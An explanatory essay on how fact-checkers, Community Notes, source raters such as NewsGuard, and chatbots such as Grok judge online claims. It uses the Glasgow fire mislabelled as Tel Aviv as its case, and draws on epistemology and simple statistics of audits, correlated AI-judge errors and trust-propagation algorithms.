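# Trusting AI and platform arbiters of truth: who sets their standards, and how far choosing sources changes beliefs

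## What an arbiter of truth does online

An arbiter of truth is a person, organisation, crowd system or AI that tells the public whether a claim is true or a source reliable. Newspapers and encyclopaedias have long done some of this. In the past decade, social media and AI companies have put the judgement next to the claim. Their labels, notes, ratings and AI answers form a credibility layer between readers and what they read. A verdict is an arbiter's judgement on a single claim, such as true, false or misleading.

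One post from the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel drew several verdicts. On 8 March 2026, a Turkish-language account on X (formerly Twitter) shared a video of a burning building. The caption described firefighters at work in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack, but the building was near Glasgow Central Station, in Scotland.

A reader who doubted the caption could have looked for a professional fact-check, an article in which journalists gather evidence on a public claim and publish a verdict with their reasons. The British charity Full Fact published one the next day, *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), which correctly placed the fire in Glasgow. The post also had a Community Note, a short piece of context that volunteers write to appear under a post. X shows a note to everyone only when contributors who usually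 disagree with each other rate it helpful. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, this note said the fire was not in Tel Aviv, but only certain types of users could see it, presumably because it had not yet won enough agreement.

An AI answer, the text a chatbot generates when asked about a claim, was the easiest thing to get. On X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, under any post and get a public reply. Grok's reply placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv and linked it to debris from Iranian missiles. A later reply changed the date to 2024 but still placed the fire in Tel Aviv. Full Fact found that Grok also mislabelled a genuine photograph of the fire as AI-made.

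A source rating, by contrast, is a score or label for the reliability of a whole outlet. If a news site had run the clip, a reader with a browser extension from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, could have seen the site's score. The reader could have learned something about the site's habits from that score, but nothing about this fire.

The correct verdicts were on a charity's website and in a note that few people could see, while the wrong one appeared publicly under the post. This is a single case, and reporters pick out cases where Grok fails. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises against trusting Grok on breaking news and conflict imagery, but cites research in which Grok may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts.

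### Six steps, and who takes each one

Every arbiter's work involves the same six steps. Someone chooses what to check, chooses the evidence, reaches a verdict and decides what to display. Readers then respond, and someone may oversee the whole process. The four kinds of arbiter differ mainly in who carries out each step.

| Step | Professional fact-check | Source rating | Community Note | AI answer on X |
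|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to check | Editors, within a platform's rules if the platform pays | The rating company | Users who request notes and contributors who write them | The user who tags the chatbot |
| Evidence | The reporter | The company's analysts | The note's author, human or AI | The model, under its developer's instructions |
| Verdict | Reporter and editors | Analysts applying the company's criteria | Contributors, through X's scoring rule | The model |
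| Display | The platform; fact-checkers control only their own sites | The company, and whoever installs or licenses the ratings | X, through the same scoring rule | X and xAI |
| Response | The reader | The reader | The reader | The reader |
| Oversight | Fact-checkers' own networks | The rating company | X | xAI |

The first step, choosing which claims to check, attracts little attention, though a claim that nobody selects never gets a verdict. Professional fact-checkers cannot check everything, so they need some rule for choosing. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, proposes that they prioritise claims that could do substantive harm to people or to society. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026), in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, describe this model and a much blunter constraint, which is that Meta, the owner of Facebook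 and Instagram, prohibits the fact-checkers it pays from checking political speech. This ban excludes fact-checking's original subject, since the practice grew out of journalism that held politicians to account for what they said.

On X, users choose which claims to submit for checking. This widens the range of claims that get checked, but it also lets partisanship influence the selection, because politically motivated users are more likely to flag posts, according to research cited in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026). Chatbots already receive more requests than any newsroom could handle. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports a research estimate of almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests on X to two AI tools, Grok and Perplexity. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two tools, and some were jokes.

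Online arbiters of truth depend on one another. Community Notes cite X itself and Wikipedia most often, but for complex claims note writers often draw on professional fact-checks, as Bozkurt and colleagues report. Grok draws on both Community Notes and professional fact-checks. In June 2025 users repeatedly asked it about an AI-generated video of a damaged Tel Aviv airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collated the replies and found that 31% of those posted before a Community Note appeared accepted the damage as real. Once the note was up, Grok began to cite it and became more accurate. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) covers a year of Grok replies that mention Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, and includes cases where Grok answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers.

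When a fact-check, a note and an AI answer agree, a reader may see three separate confirmations even if the note and the AI answer both rely on the fact-check. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore also weaken the notes and AI answers meant to replace them, though none of these studies measured how much.

Arbiters also give different kinds of verdicts. A fact-checker rules on whether a claim is true, while Community Notes contributors vote on whether a note is *helpful*. Some claims fit neither form well. After the 2024 floods in Valencia, a story spread about hidden deaths at a parking structure. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es responded with what they call an "argument-check", in which they asked what would have to hold for the story to be true and gave the public critical questions to ask about it.

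Platforms have almost complete control over how fact-checks are displayed. A fact-checker can publish on its own site, but the platform decides whether people who see the claim in their feed also see the result. Research by Botan, which Stremlau and colleagues summarise, found the same imbalance under the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. The code mentions fact-checkers, but the platforms carry it out and hold the data, to which fact-checkers get only limited access.

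Professional fact-checkers have the most developed oversight. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets standards of non-partisanship, transparency and method, and organisations must pass an independent verification before joining. But Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John studied the separate European network and found that how members correct their own errors depends more on each organisation's culture than on shared norms, and that the standard-setting bodies do not systematically supervise these corrections. Contributors to Community Notes are anonymous or pseudonymous, and several fact-checkers complained to Bozkurt and colleagues that outsiders cannot tell who writes the notes, who rates them or what standards apply.

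Attempts to correct Grok can fail, as they did with a second video from the same week in March 2026. The footage was real and showed fire running along drainage canals in Tehran after Israeli strikes, but Grok identified it as a 2017 California wildfire. Users added notes to Grok's reply and posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, then publicly told the chatbot to revise its answer in line with the Community Note, but Grok repeated the error. RTÉ asked X about this and similar cases and got no response.

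### From newsroom project to platform feature

Fact-checking became a distinct kind of journalism in the United States in the 2000s, with the launch of FactCheck.org in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007. Both mainly checked politicians' statements. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) was founded in 2015 and began to write common rules for organisations in many countries.

Facebook turned fact-checking from a small field into an industry. In December 2016, after a US presidential election in which false stories had spread widely on the site, it started a programme in which outside fact-checkers rated posts. Facebook labelled the posts they rated false and showed them to fewer people. Payments from platforms, especially Meta, then financed a rapid expansion of fact-checking. They also changed the work, as fact-checkers who had written about politicians for readers now went through a queue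 of viral posts for a company, under its rules.

Twitter tried a different approach in 2021 with Birdwatch, a pilot in which volunteers wrote the corrections and which later became Community Notes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and adopt its own notes system. TikTok has since added a version called Footnotes. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, companies say they make such changes because fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume and are politically biased, platforms have enforced fact-checkers' verdicts too heavily, and the public trusts fact-checkers less than before.

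In Bozkurt and colleagues' interviews with 29 fact-checkers, interviewees repeatedly acknowledged that there are more false claims than the profession can check, and that volunteers could cover local or emerging stories that professionals miss. But they did not accept that volunteers' notes and professional fact-checks can replace each other. One called this "one-in, one-out" view "terrible thinking", because notes come too slowly on contentious issues and their writers lack the expertise for hard ones. The interviewees' income depends partly on the answer, so their view deserves some skepticism. However, separate research supports them, finding that notes on complex claims often rely on professional fact-checks.

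Meta's decision came as fact-checking organisations were losing other funding. Stremlau and colleagues date significant cuts to early 2025, when the second Trump administration took office, and describe crises of finance, technology and legitimacy that reinforce each other. Fact-checkers had been a promising remedy for misinformation in the mid-2010s, but ten years later populist movements and advocates of a less regulated internet were calling them censors.

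Users began putting their questions straight to chatbots at about the time X announced, in June 2025, that it would admit AI note writers to Community Notes. These are automated accounts that propose notes for human contributors to rate. Chatbots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used three months of data from before Grok's introduction to project what participation in Community Notes would have been without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. The result is suggestive at most, because three months is a short base for a trend and other things could have lowered participation in the same period. If the result holds up, Grok is reducing participation in Community Notes, which it relies on as a source.

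### How many people get their verdicts from AI

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, describes the people who get news from chatbots as a small but growing share of the public. The report is based on an annual survey of news audiences around the world. In the 2026 edition, 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% in 2025. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* adds that use is not rising in the United States or Britain. Far more people use generative AI tools for any purpose. Across six countries, weekly use rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

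Surveys also find much higher use of AI when they ask about information in general. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports on a later Reuters Institute survey of nine countries, in which 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. A person who asks Grok whether a war video is genuine might answer yes to that question and no to the one about news, so the 10% figure probably understates how many people consult an AI arbiter. Others see AI summaries without asking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week. Yet only 12% are comfortable with news produced entirely by AI. Many people evidently accept AI as a way to find things out but not as a producer of news, and a verdict on a disputed post falls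 somewhere between the two.

This raises three questions. The first is whether a credibility layer solves the problem of trust or moves it to whoever builds the layer. A reader who cannot judge a video may turn to an arbiter, but then has to judge the arbiter, which may be no easier. The second is how far the layer's effect is limited by readers' existing preferences for certain outlets and distrust of certain arbiters. The third is who sets the criteria, and who can make them change those criteria. Each of the six steps needs criteria for what is worth checking, what counts as good evidence and when a verdict is firm enough to display.

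## Whether a fact-checker removes the need for trust or moves it

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guardians. Applied to fact-checking, the question becomes an argument.

1. A reader meets a claim and cannot check it.
2. The reader therefore needs an arbiter's verdict.
3. The verdict gives the reader a reason to believe something only if the reader has some reason to think the arbiter reliable.
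4. The reader cannot get that reason by checking the arbiter's verdicts, since those concern the very claims the reader cannot check. So the reader must ask someone else about the arbiter.
5. That someone is a second arbiter, and the reader needs a reason to think the second one reliable too.
6. The reader therefore either keeps asking forever or at some point trusts an arbiter for no reason.

The argument that a credibility layer never reduces the trust readers need, but only moves it to whoever built the layer, is unsound as it stands, mainly because step 4 leaves out most of what people can find out about an arbiter. If it were sound, adding another layer would not help either. Parts of the argument do hold, and they are a bigger problem for AI arbiters than for human ones.

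### Where a chain of trust has to end

Readers can avoid the problem by not forming a view, which is often sensible with a war video from an unknown account, but nobody can do this with everything. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) starts from how little evidence anyone holds for ordinary beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it. The layperson needs good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons.

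Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team got a given number in it. A person who insisted on first-hand evidence for everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to others.

Hardwig also comes very close to the regress argument. Someone who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors, but this only extends and refines the reliance on experts. Hardwig adds that a sound chain of appeals must end with a person who has the evidence, a condition the regress argument leaves out. For the Glasgow fire, the chain meets this condition if someone in it compared the footage with the street. Readers don't have to make the comparison themselves, but they need some reason to think that someone did.

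A chatbot makes this harder to judge because its reply can sound equally confident whether it relies on a careful fact-check or on other posts that repeat the false caption.

Some philosophers would stop the regress earlier by rejecting step 3. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that a bare assertion already gives the hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman (2001) objects in *Experts* that this default doesn't help when two sources contradict each other. When Full Fact placed the fire in Glasgow and Grok placed it in Tel Aviv, a reader with some reason to believe each still had to choose between them.

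### What a novice can find out about an expert

Goldman's subject is this choice. A novice hears two experts disagree, has no usable opinion on the matter and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
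- the experts' track records

All five avoid step 4 because they let the reader judge an arbiter without first settling the disputed claim. Some work better than others when the arbiter is a machine.

Novices usually cannot assess an expert's premises, so Goldman looks at how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. In a chatbot, smoothness is almost no evidence of knowledge. Grok's wrong answer about the fire included a detail about missile debris, which made it sound better informed than a plain "I don't know" would have. An AI's argument is useful to a novice mainly when it points to something the novice can look at, such as a photograph of the same street, because the novice can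 then check a small part of the claim.

Credentials are also less informative about an AI than about a person. A medical degree is informative because human skills tend to go together, so a doctor who passed the examinations can probably handle many cases that were not in them. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a test score, and it is less clear how well a score on old political claims predicts accuracy on footage from a war that started last week.

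Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind for a novice to get, and it can be strong. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A chatbot has no financial interest of its own, but its developer has commercial and sometimes political interests, and writes the model's instructions. Readers can find out who owns the company, but they usually can't tell whether the owner's interests have affected a particular answer. Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole discipline is harder for novices to detect than one expert's conflict of interest. A slant in a widely used chatbot is more like a discipline-wide bias, since it would affect every user's answers.

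That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers, even though this seems to require expertise, because laypeople can sometimes answer a question later that they could not answer before. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right in advance must have some method, even if onlookers don't know what it is. Likewise, a reader who could not place the fire on 8 March could do so once reports from Glasgow had appeared, and could then mark Grok's answer wrong.

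This kind of evidence carries over to AI better than any of the others. A researcher can test a chatbot on a thousand old cases in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a doctor. But the researcher has to avoid questions whose answers the model can look up. A developer can also replace the model overnight, and the record then describes a model that no longer answers users' questions.

Goldman acknowledges that novices will only occasionally have track records to consult, and that jurors cannot collect them for the witnesses before them. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople would need expertise to use Goldman's criteria well. That seems right about arguments and credentials. It is less convincing about track records, because much of the work of checking them is waiting and counting, although choosing a fair set of past cases does take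 skill.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose a fact-checker, a Community Note and a chatbot all call a caption false. How much more should a reader believe it than if only the fact-checker had? Goldman answers with a short calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that the caption is false. Suppose arbiter X gives the right verdict nine times in ten, whether the caption is true or false. X's verdict of "false" is then nine times as likely if H holds as if it does not, so it multiplies the odds on H by 9. When a second arbiter, Y, agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

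P(Y agrees with X, given H) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, given not-H)

If Y is just as accurate and works independently, this factor is also 9. A reader who started at even odds goes to 90% after the first verdict and to almost 99% after the second. If Y always repeats X, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the reader should stay at 90%. The same is true if Y repeats X's verdict in only 80% of cases, regardless of whether X is right, because the factor is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is also 1.

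So Y's agreement adds weight only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, reports a qualification from the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey that people who all rely on the same specialists can still add weight if they had good reasons for choosing them. A chatbot that cites a fact-check could add weight in this way, provided it tends to pass over bad ones. Grok's record is mixed, since a correct note improved its answers about the Tel Aviv airport video but not about the Tehran fire.

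Asking several AI models can yield far fewer independent opinions than the number of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this with a panel of nine AI judges on a labelling task. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation r, the effective number of independent votes is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), which here gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the entire set.

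Choosing more accurate models does not obviously help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture, and also if they are individually more accurate. Mixing different types of AI may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with a different kind of automated grader. None of these experiments used disputed news claims, so the figure of 2.2 should not be applied to them directly. Still, a reader who gets the same answer from three chatbots should probably count it as well under three independent opinions.

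### Readers who have already ruled the arbiter out

So far the reader has been undecided about whom to trust. Nguyen describes two situations where this is not the case, which people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, a person doesn't hear relevant voices because their network leaves them out, perhaps by accident. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to regard them as dishonest or unreliable.

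A credibility layer can help readers in a bubble by attaching to a post the correction that their friends never shared. In an echo chamber, though, members already distrust the source of the label. The label can even backfire, through a mechanism that Nguyen takes from the philosopher Endre Begby. If a leader has told followers that the platform will mark their posts as false, each label confirms the prediction and gives the followers some reason to trust the leader more.

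Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child sex trafficking ring. A believer went in with an assault rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other members of his online forum concluded that he was a paid actor. He had gone to look in person, which no fact-checker could do for him, but they still dismissed his testimony because of what they believed about anyone who contradicted the theory.

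People in this position may be using Goldman's evidence diligently. They look for bias in the mainstream press and find it everywhere. They discount agreement among outsiders because they believe all the outsiders get their views from one source. Nguyen calls this an inversion of the usual mistake, since it treats independent witnesses as copies of one another. The suspicion is sometimes partly correct, as when a chatbot's verdict does come from a fact-check, and this is awkward for the credibility layer.

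It is harder to say how common echo chambers are. Research showing that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites counts against bubbles, but Nguyen is right that it does not count against echo chambers, whose members can read the other side's news and dismiss it. For the same reason, the usual data on media diets cannot confirm the theory, and researchers would need to measure trust directly. Nguyen's only evidence on how people escape is the story of Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi and a young star of white nationalist radio. Black began to change after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, repeatedly invited Black to Shabbat dinners. Black came to trust an outsider before reconsidering the facts, whereas a label under a post presents the facts before the reader has come to trust their source.

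### Guards who watch one another

Step 5 of the regress assumes that each arbiter needs a new arbiter above it. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) disputes this. An infinite line of guardians would be no use, because "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", but three guards may be enough. Suppose one guards treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. If the first also watches the third, the chain becomes a circle and every guard is watched.

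Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must produce truthful behaviour. In one of his examples it failed to, because members of an agency who took bribes passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks they acted out of self-interest, since the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame. He also allows for "intervenors", whose ethics lead them to enforce rules honestly, and for voters, who stand above all the other guardians because they can remove officials.

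For arbiters of truth, this suggests that a circle works only if each member can see the evidence behind another's verdicts, benefits from exposing mistakes, and can penalise the other for them. The arrangements described so far often lack at least one of these conditions. Public corrections, even from an X executive, did not change Grok's answer about the Tehran fire. Meta's fact-checkers could criticise Meta, but Meta paid them and could end the programme, as it did in the United States. Readers can abandon an arbiter, much as voters can remove an official, but only if someone has shown them its errors.

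Arbiters who check each other need to be independent because they can be honestly wrong as well as corrupt. Hurwicz needed to consider only corrupt guards, and the remedy for corruption is incentives. But three honest guards with the same blind spot will approve each other's mistakes, and chatbots that learned from much the same text could plausibly do the same. Hardwig's condition applies to circles as well as chains. In Hurwicz's version, the first guard watches the treasure. If all three guards watched only each other, their reports could still agree after the treasure was gone.

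### One central AI or many human rivals

Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, argues that a central AI arbiter fails these tests and that rival human intermediaries do better. Williams uses "intermediaries" to mean the journalists, podcasters, campaigners and others who carry information from researchers to the public. Williams is criticizing the "techno-legal approach", in which a law or policy requires platforms to act on misinformation and AI does the fact-checking, demoting and deleting.

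The central objection is that the case for trusting an AI fact-checker is circular. To know that the items it flagged are really misinformation, its designers must know that the process that flagged them is reliable, but to know that, they must already know that the items are really misinformation. Designers can test only a very small sample of its decisions. They can also defer to expert consensus, but the consensus least likely to be revised covers facts like the Sun being a star, which people seldom argue about in politics.

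Williams adds that AI mostly picks up the generic features of misinformation and does badly on hard cases. The recurring example is the phrase "killer vaccine". Some people do die after vaccination, so parts of the story can be accurate, but the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. The phrase also assumes a standard of safety that people rarely apply to anything else. A human intermediary who knows an audience can explain this in terms that the audience accepts, and rivals can attack a poor explanation. An algorithm that deletes the phrase explains nothing, and may leave those who believed it feeling that the system is against them.

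Defenders of automation can fairly reply that AI offers speed and volume, as Williams grants. Professional fact-checkers say there are more false claims than they can check, and even a superb human explanation doesn't help a reader who never receives it. More importantly, the circularity is not unique to AI. Anyone who says that contest among human intermediaries tends to favour the truth must also know which side was right in past contests. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* acknowledges a version of this, which it calls the symmetry problem: whatever good intermediaries do to win an audience's trust, bad ones can imitate. It argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, so open contest is safer than pretending to have one. Even if that is true, it is not evidence that contest finds the truth more often than a machine would.

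One way out of the circle is to test the AI on a set of claims that can later be settled without relying on it or its designers, as the location of the Glasgow fire was. On this view, people can rely on an AI partly as they rely on a thermometer, which nobody expects to give reasons. Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend a similar view in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, arguing that a system can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI can in principle deserve epistemic trust.

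After these replies, the two sides are closer than they first seemed. Williams accepts AI as one intermediary among many, as long as people can contest its verdicts. A note or chatbot reply under a post leaves the post in place for others to argue about, so the case against deletion applies less strongly to it. The worry about centralisation still applies if most readers put their questions to the same two or three chatbots. The objection that designers can test just a small sample is only partly right.

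### What an audit of 50 verdicts can show

Suppose an auditor draws 50 of an arbiter's verdicts at random, checks each one properly and finds no errors. If the arbiter's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the arbiter is wrong in no more than about 6% of its verdicts.

The bound hardly depends on the total number of verdicts. An auditor learns about as much from fifty random verdicts when the arbiter has issued five million as when it has issued five thousand. Williams is therefore wrong to treat a tiny sample as an objection to an audit of the average.

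A fact-checker moves the need for trust to its contested verdicts, which a random audit can miss. Suppose these make up 2% of the total. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. An arbiter that gets every contested claim wrong and everything else right would therefore have an overall error rate of 2% and a 36% chance of passing the audit without an error. Even a perfect score only puts the overall error rate below about 6%, so the arbiter could still be wrong on all the claims that people most wanted it to settle.

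The auditor can sample the contested verdicts separately. A random sample would have to include 2,500 verdicts to yield about 50 contested ones, so it is much less work to identify the contested verdicts first and sample from those. But the auditor still has to rule on 50 hard claims, and the people who dispute the arbiter's verdicts will probably dispute the auditor's as well. An auditor who shares the arbiter's blind spots will also miss some of its errors. If the audit catches only half of the errors in the verdicts it examines, a clean result puts the error rate below about 12%, not 6%, and readers can't tell from the result which limit applies.

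The reader now has to trust the auditor, which looks like step 5 again, but each check is smaller than the one before. If the auditor publishes all 50 cases with the evidence, a sceptic can recheck a few. If the auditor has wrongly passed 10 of the 50, a sceptic who rechecks five at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of those 10. Rechecking ten raises the chance to 92%. The regress remains but shrinks quickly, as long as the sceptic can assess the evidence.

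Checking an arbiter therefore takes less work than checking claims when many verdicts come from the same unchanged process and many readers can share the result. If a proper check takes an hour, an audit of 50 verdicts takes 50 hours. That is too much for one person with three doubtful videos, who should check those or leave them alone, but it is little for a chatbot that answers hundreds of thousands of questions. The saving lasts until the developer changes the model. An audit of verdicts also misses claims that the arbiter never took up, and it counts a wrong date in an old anecdote the same as a wrong city in a report about a war.

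## How news sources are rated, and what the ratings assume

Checking claims one at a time is slow, so source raters judge an outlet once and apply the score to everything it publishes. This treats all of an outlet's articles as equally good, which is rarely true. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that even poor sites often reprint accurate agency reports.

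### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard employs journalists to judge each site against nine criteria, worth 100 points in total. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, groups the first five criteria in the table below as "credibility" and the other four as "transparency". The last column shows whether an analyst has to know if the site's claims are true to judge each criterion.

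| Criterion | Points | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Accuracy |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Both |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | Procedure |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | Procedure |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Accuracy |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Procedure |
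| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Procedure |
| Says who is in charge | 5 | Procedure |
| Names its writers | 5 | Procedure |

Half the points are for procedure, which can give odd results. A site that publishes a lot of false content loses 22 points, and probably 18 more, because NewsGuard lists false content as a reason to fail the 18-point criterion too. If the site passes everything else, it scores 60, which NewsGuard calls "Credible with Exceptions". A blog on which every statement is true, but which mixes news with opinion, publishes no corrections and doesn't say who owns, runs or writes it, scores 57.5, or "Proceed with Caution". It could fail on corrections because it made no errors, since NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year.

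Both sites are invented, and a real site full of falsehoods would probably fail on headlines or corrections too. There are also good reasons to score procedure. An analyst can see whether a site has a corrections page, but would need hundreds of fact-checks to measure its error rate. NewsGuard adds that there is no liberal or conservative way to post corrections. The rating does assume, though, that newsrooms with good procedures are more often right, which is plausible but needs testing.

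The criterion worth the most points also depends most on judgement. A site fails it by publishing enough false content to signify, "in NewsGuard's judgment", a clear disregard for accuracy. Two careful analysts could therefore score a borderline site 22 points apart. NewsGuard accepts that all-or-nothing scoring is less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible across thousands of sites.

NewsGuard used to show a green mark for sites that scored 60 or above, the pass mark, and a red one for those below. It now shows the score instead, for reasons explained in its *Note to Users*. A green mark could hide failed criteria. In 2019 Fox News had one despite failing three of the nine (News Literacy Matters, 2019). By September 2022 its score was 57, according to Lin and colleagues' data.

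Before NewsGuard publishes a failing judgement, its analyst asks the outlet for comment and includes any answer in the "Nutrition Label", the written explanation of the score. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives review each label, and NewsGuard publishes complaints on its site. It says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after hearing from its analysts. But NewsGuard both writes the criteria and judges outlets against them, so an outlet that objects to a criterion can only complain to NewsGuard.

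### A chatbot that uses only approved sources

In June 2026, NewsGuard launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that it says answers only from 12,000 sources its journalists have vetted. There is some demand for this kind of help. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

NewsGuard excludes publishers that score below 60 and those that repeatedly promote provably false claims. The second rule should exclude the first invented site above. *How Can You Trust the News?* (Battelle, 2026) describes 41 editorial safeguards and a planned charge of $6 a month after some free queries. Battelle likes the product but was an early adviser to NewsGuard and holds shares in it.

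NewsGuard's scores also appear beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state agency TASS, NewsGuard displayed TASS's score of 15 out of 100, so the reader could see both the source and the warning. NewsGuard AI removes such a source before readers see anything, which makes it much harder for them to notice when they disagree with a rating.

NewsGuard also promises publishers half of the chatbot's revenue, but only those scoring at least 60 can earn a share. This gives outlets a reason to improve, and gives NewsGuard a commercial reason to keep popular ones at 60 or above. There is no evidence that this has affected a score. Even with a perfect list of sources, a language model could still misinterpret an article.

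### Trust that spreads from a few chosen sites

No team of journalists can rate the entire web. In 2004 Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed that people should judge a small number of "seed" sites and an algorithm should spread trust from them along links. The idea is that good pages seldom link to bad ones. In simple form:

trust of a page = 0.85 × (trust passed on by pages that link to it) + 0.15 × (its seed share)

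A page divides the trust it passes on equally among its links. Every seed page gets the same seed share, and all other pages get zero. A computer repeats the calculation about 20 times, until the order of the pages settles.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on 31 million sites with 178 seeds. To find the seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them, took the top 25,000, and dropped those that no major web directory listed. Gyöngyi, who had watched search-engine experts at work, then inspected 1,250 of the rest by hand. They kept only sites with an identifiable institution behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company.

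The method was good at finding spam. When Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted sites into 20 bands by TrustRank, they found almost no spam in the top five bands. With PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, almost 20% of the second band was spam. But more than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so unless they were seeds they got no trust, however good they were. Spam here means pages built to mislead a search engine, so an honest site full of mistakes could still score well.

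### Estimating sources and claims together

A team at Google tried to measure accuracy directly. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from the web, such as Barack Obama's nationality. They then estimated which facts were true and which sources were accurate, each from the other:

- accuracy of a source = the average probability that its claims are true
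- weight of a source = log(n × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers
- the probability of an answer rises with the total weight of the sources that give it

This is circular, so the calculation needs a starting point. By default every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8, and the computer then updates its estimates of the facts and the sources in turn until the numbers stop changing. The model also estimates how often the software misread a page, so that it doesn't lower a site's accuracy score for the software's mistakes.

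The scores differed sharply from popularity rankings. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for Knowledge-Based Trust. Dong and colleagues also checked 100 high-scoring sites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of these had a high PageRank.

Human judgement improved the results. When the team set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, the main model's average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied more than half of the answers used to score the model, so part of this gain may just be closer agreement with Freebase.

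The method has two limits that matter for news. It needs claims with a short, fixed answer, which "the minister misled parliament" doesn't have. It also treats sources as independent, so if four sites copy a fifth, the formula counts five votes. Dong and colleagues had no way to detect copying across billions of pages.

### Three outlets against two

Suppose outlets A, B and C report that a minister has resigned, and D and E deny it. With equal weights, the claim wins 3 to 2. If someone at the platform then checks D by hand and gives it a seed weight of 3, the claim loses 3 to 4, although no outlet has published anything new.

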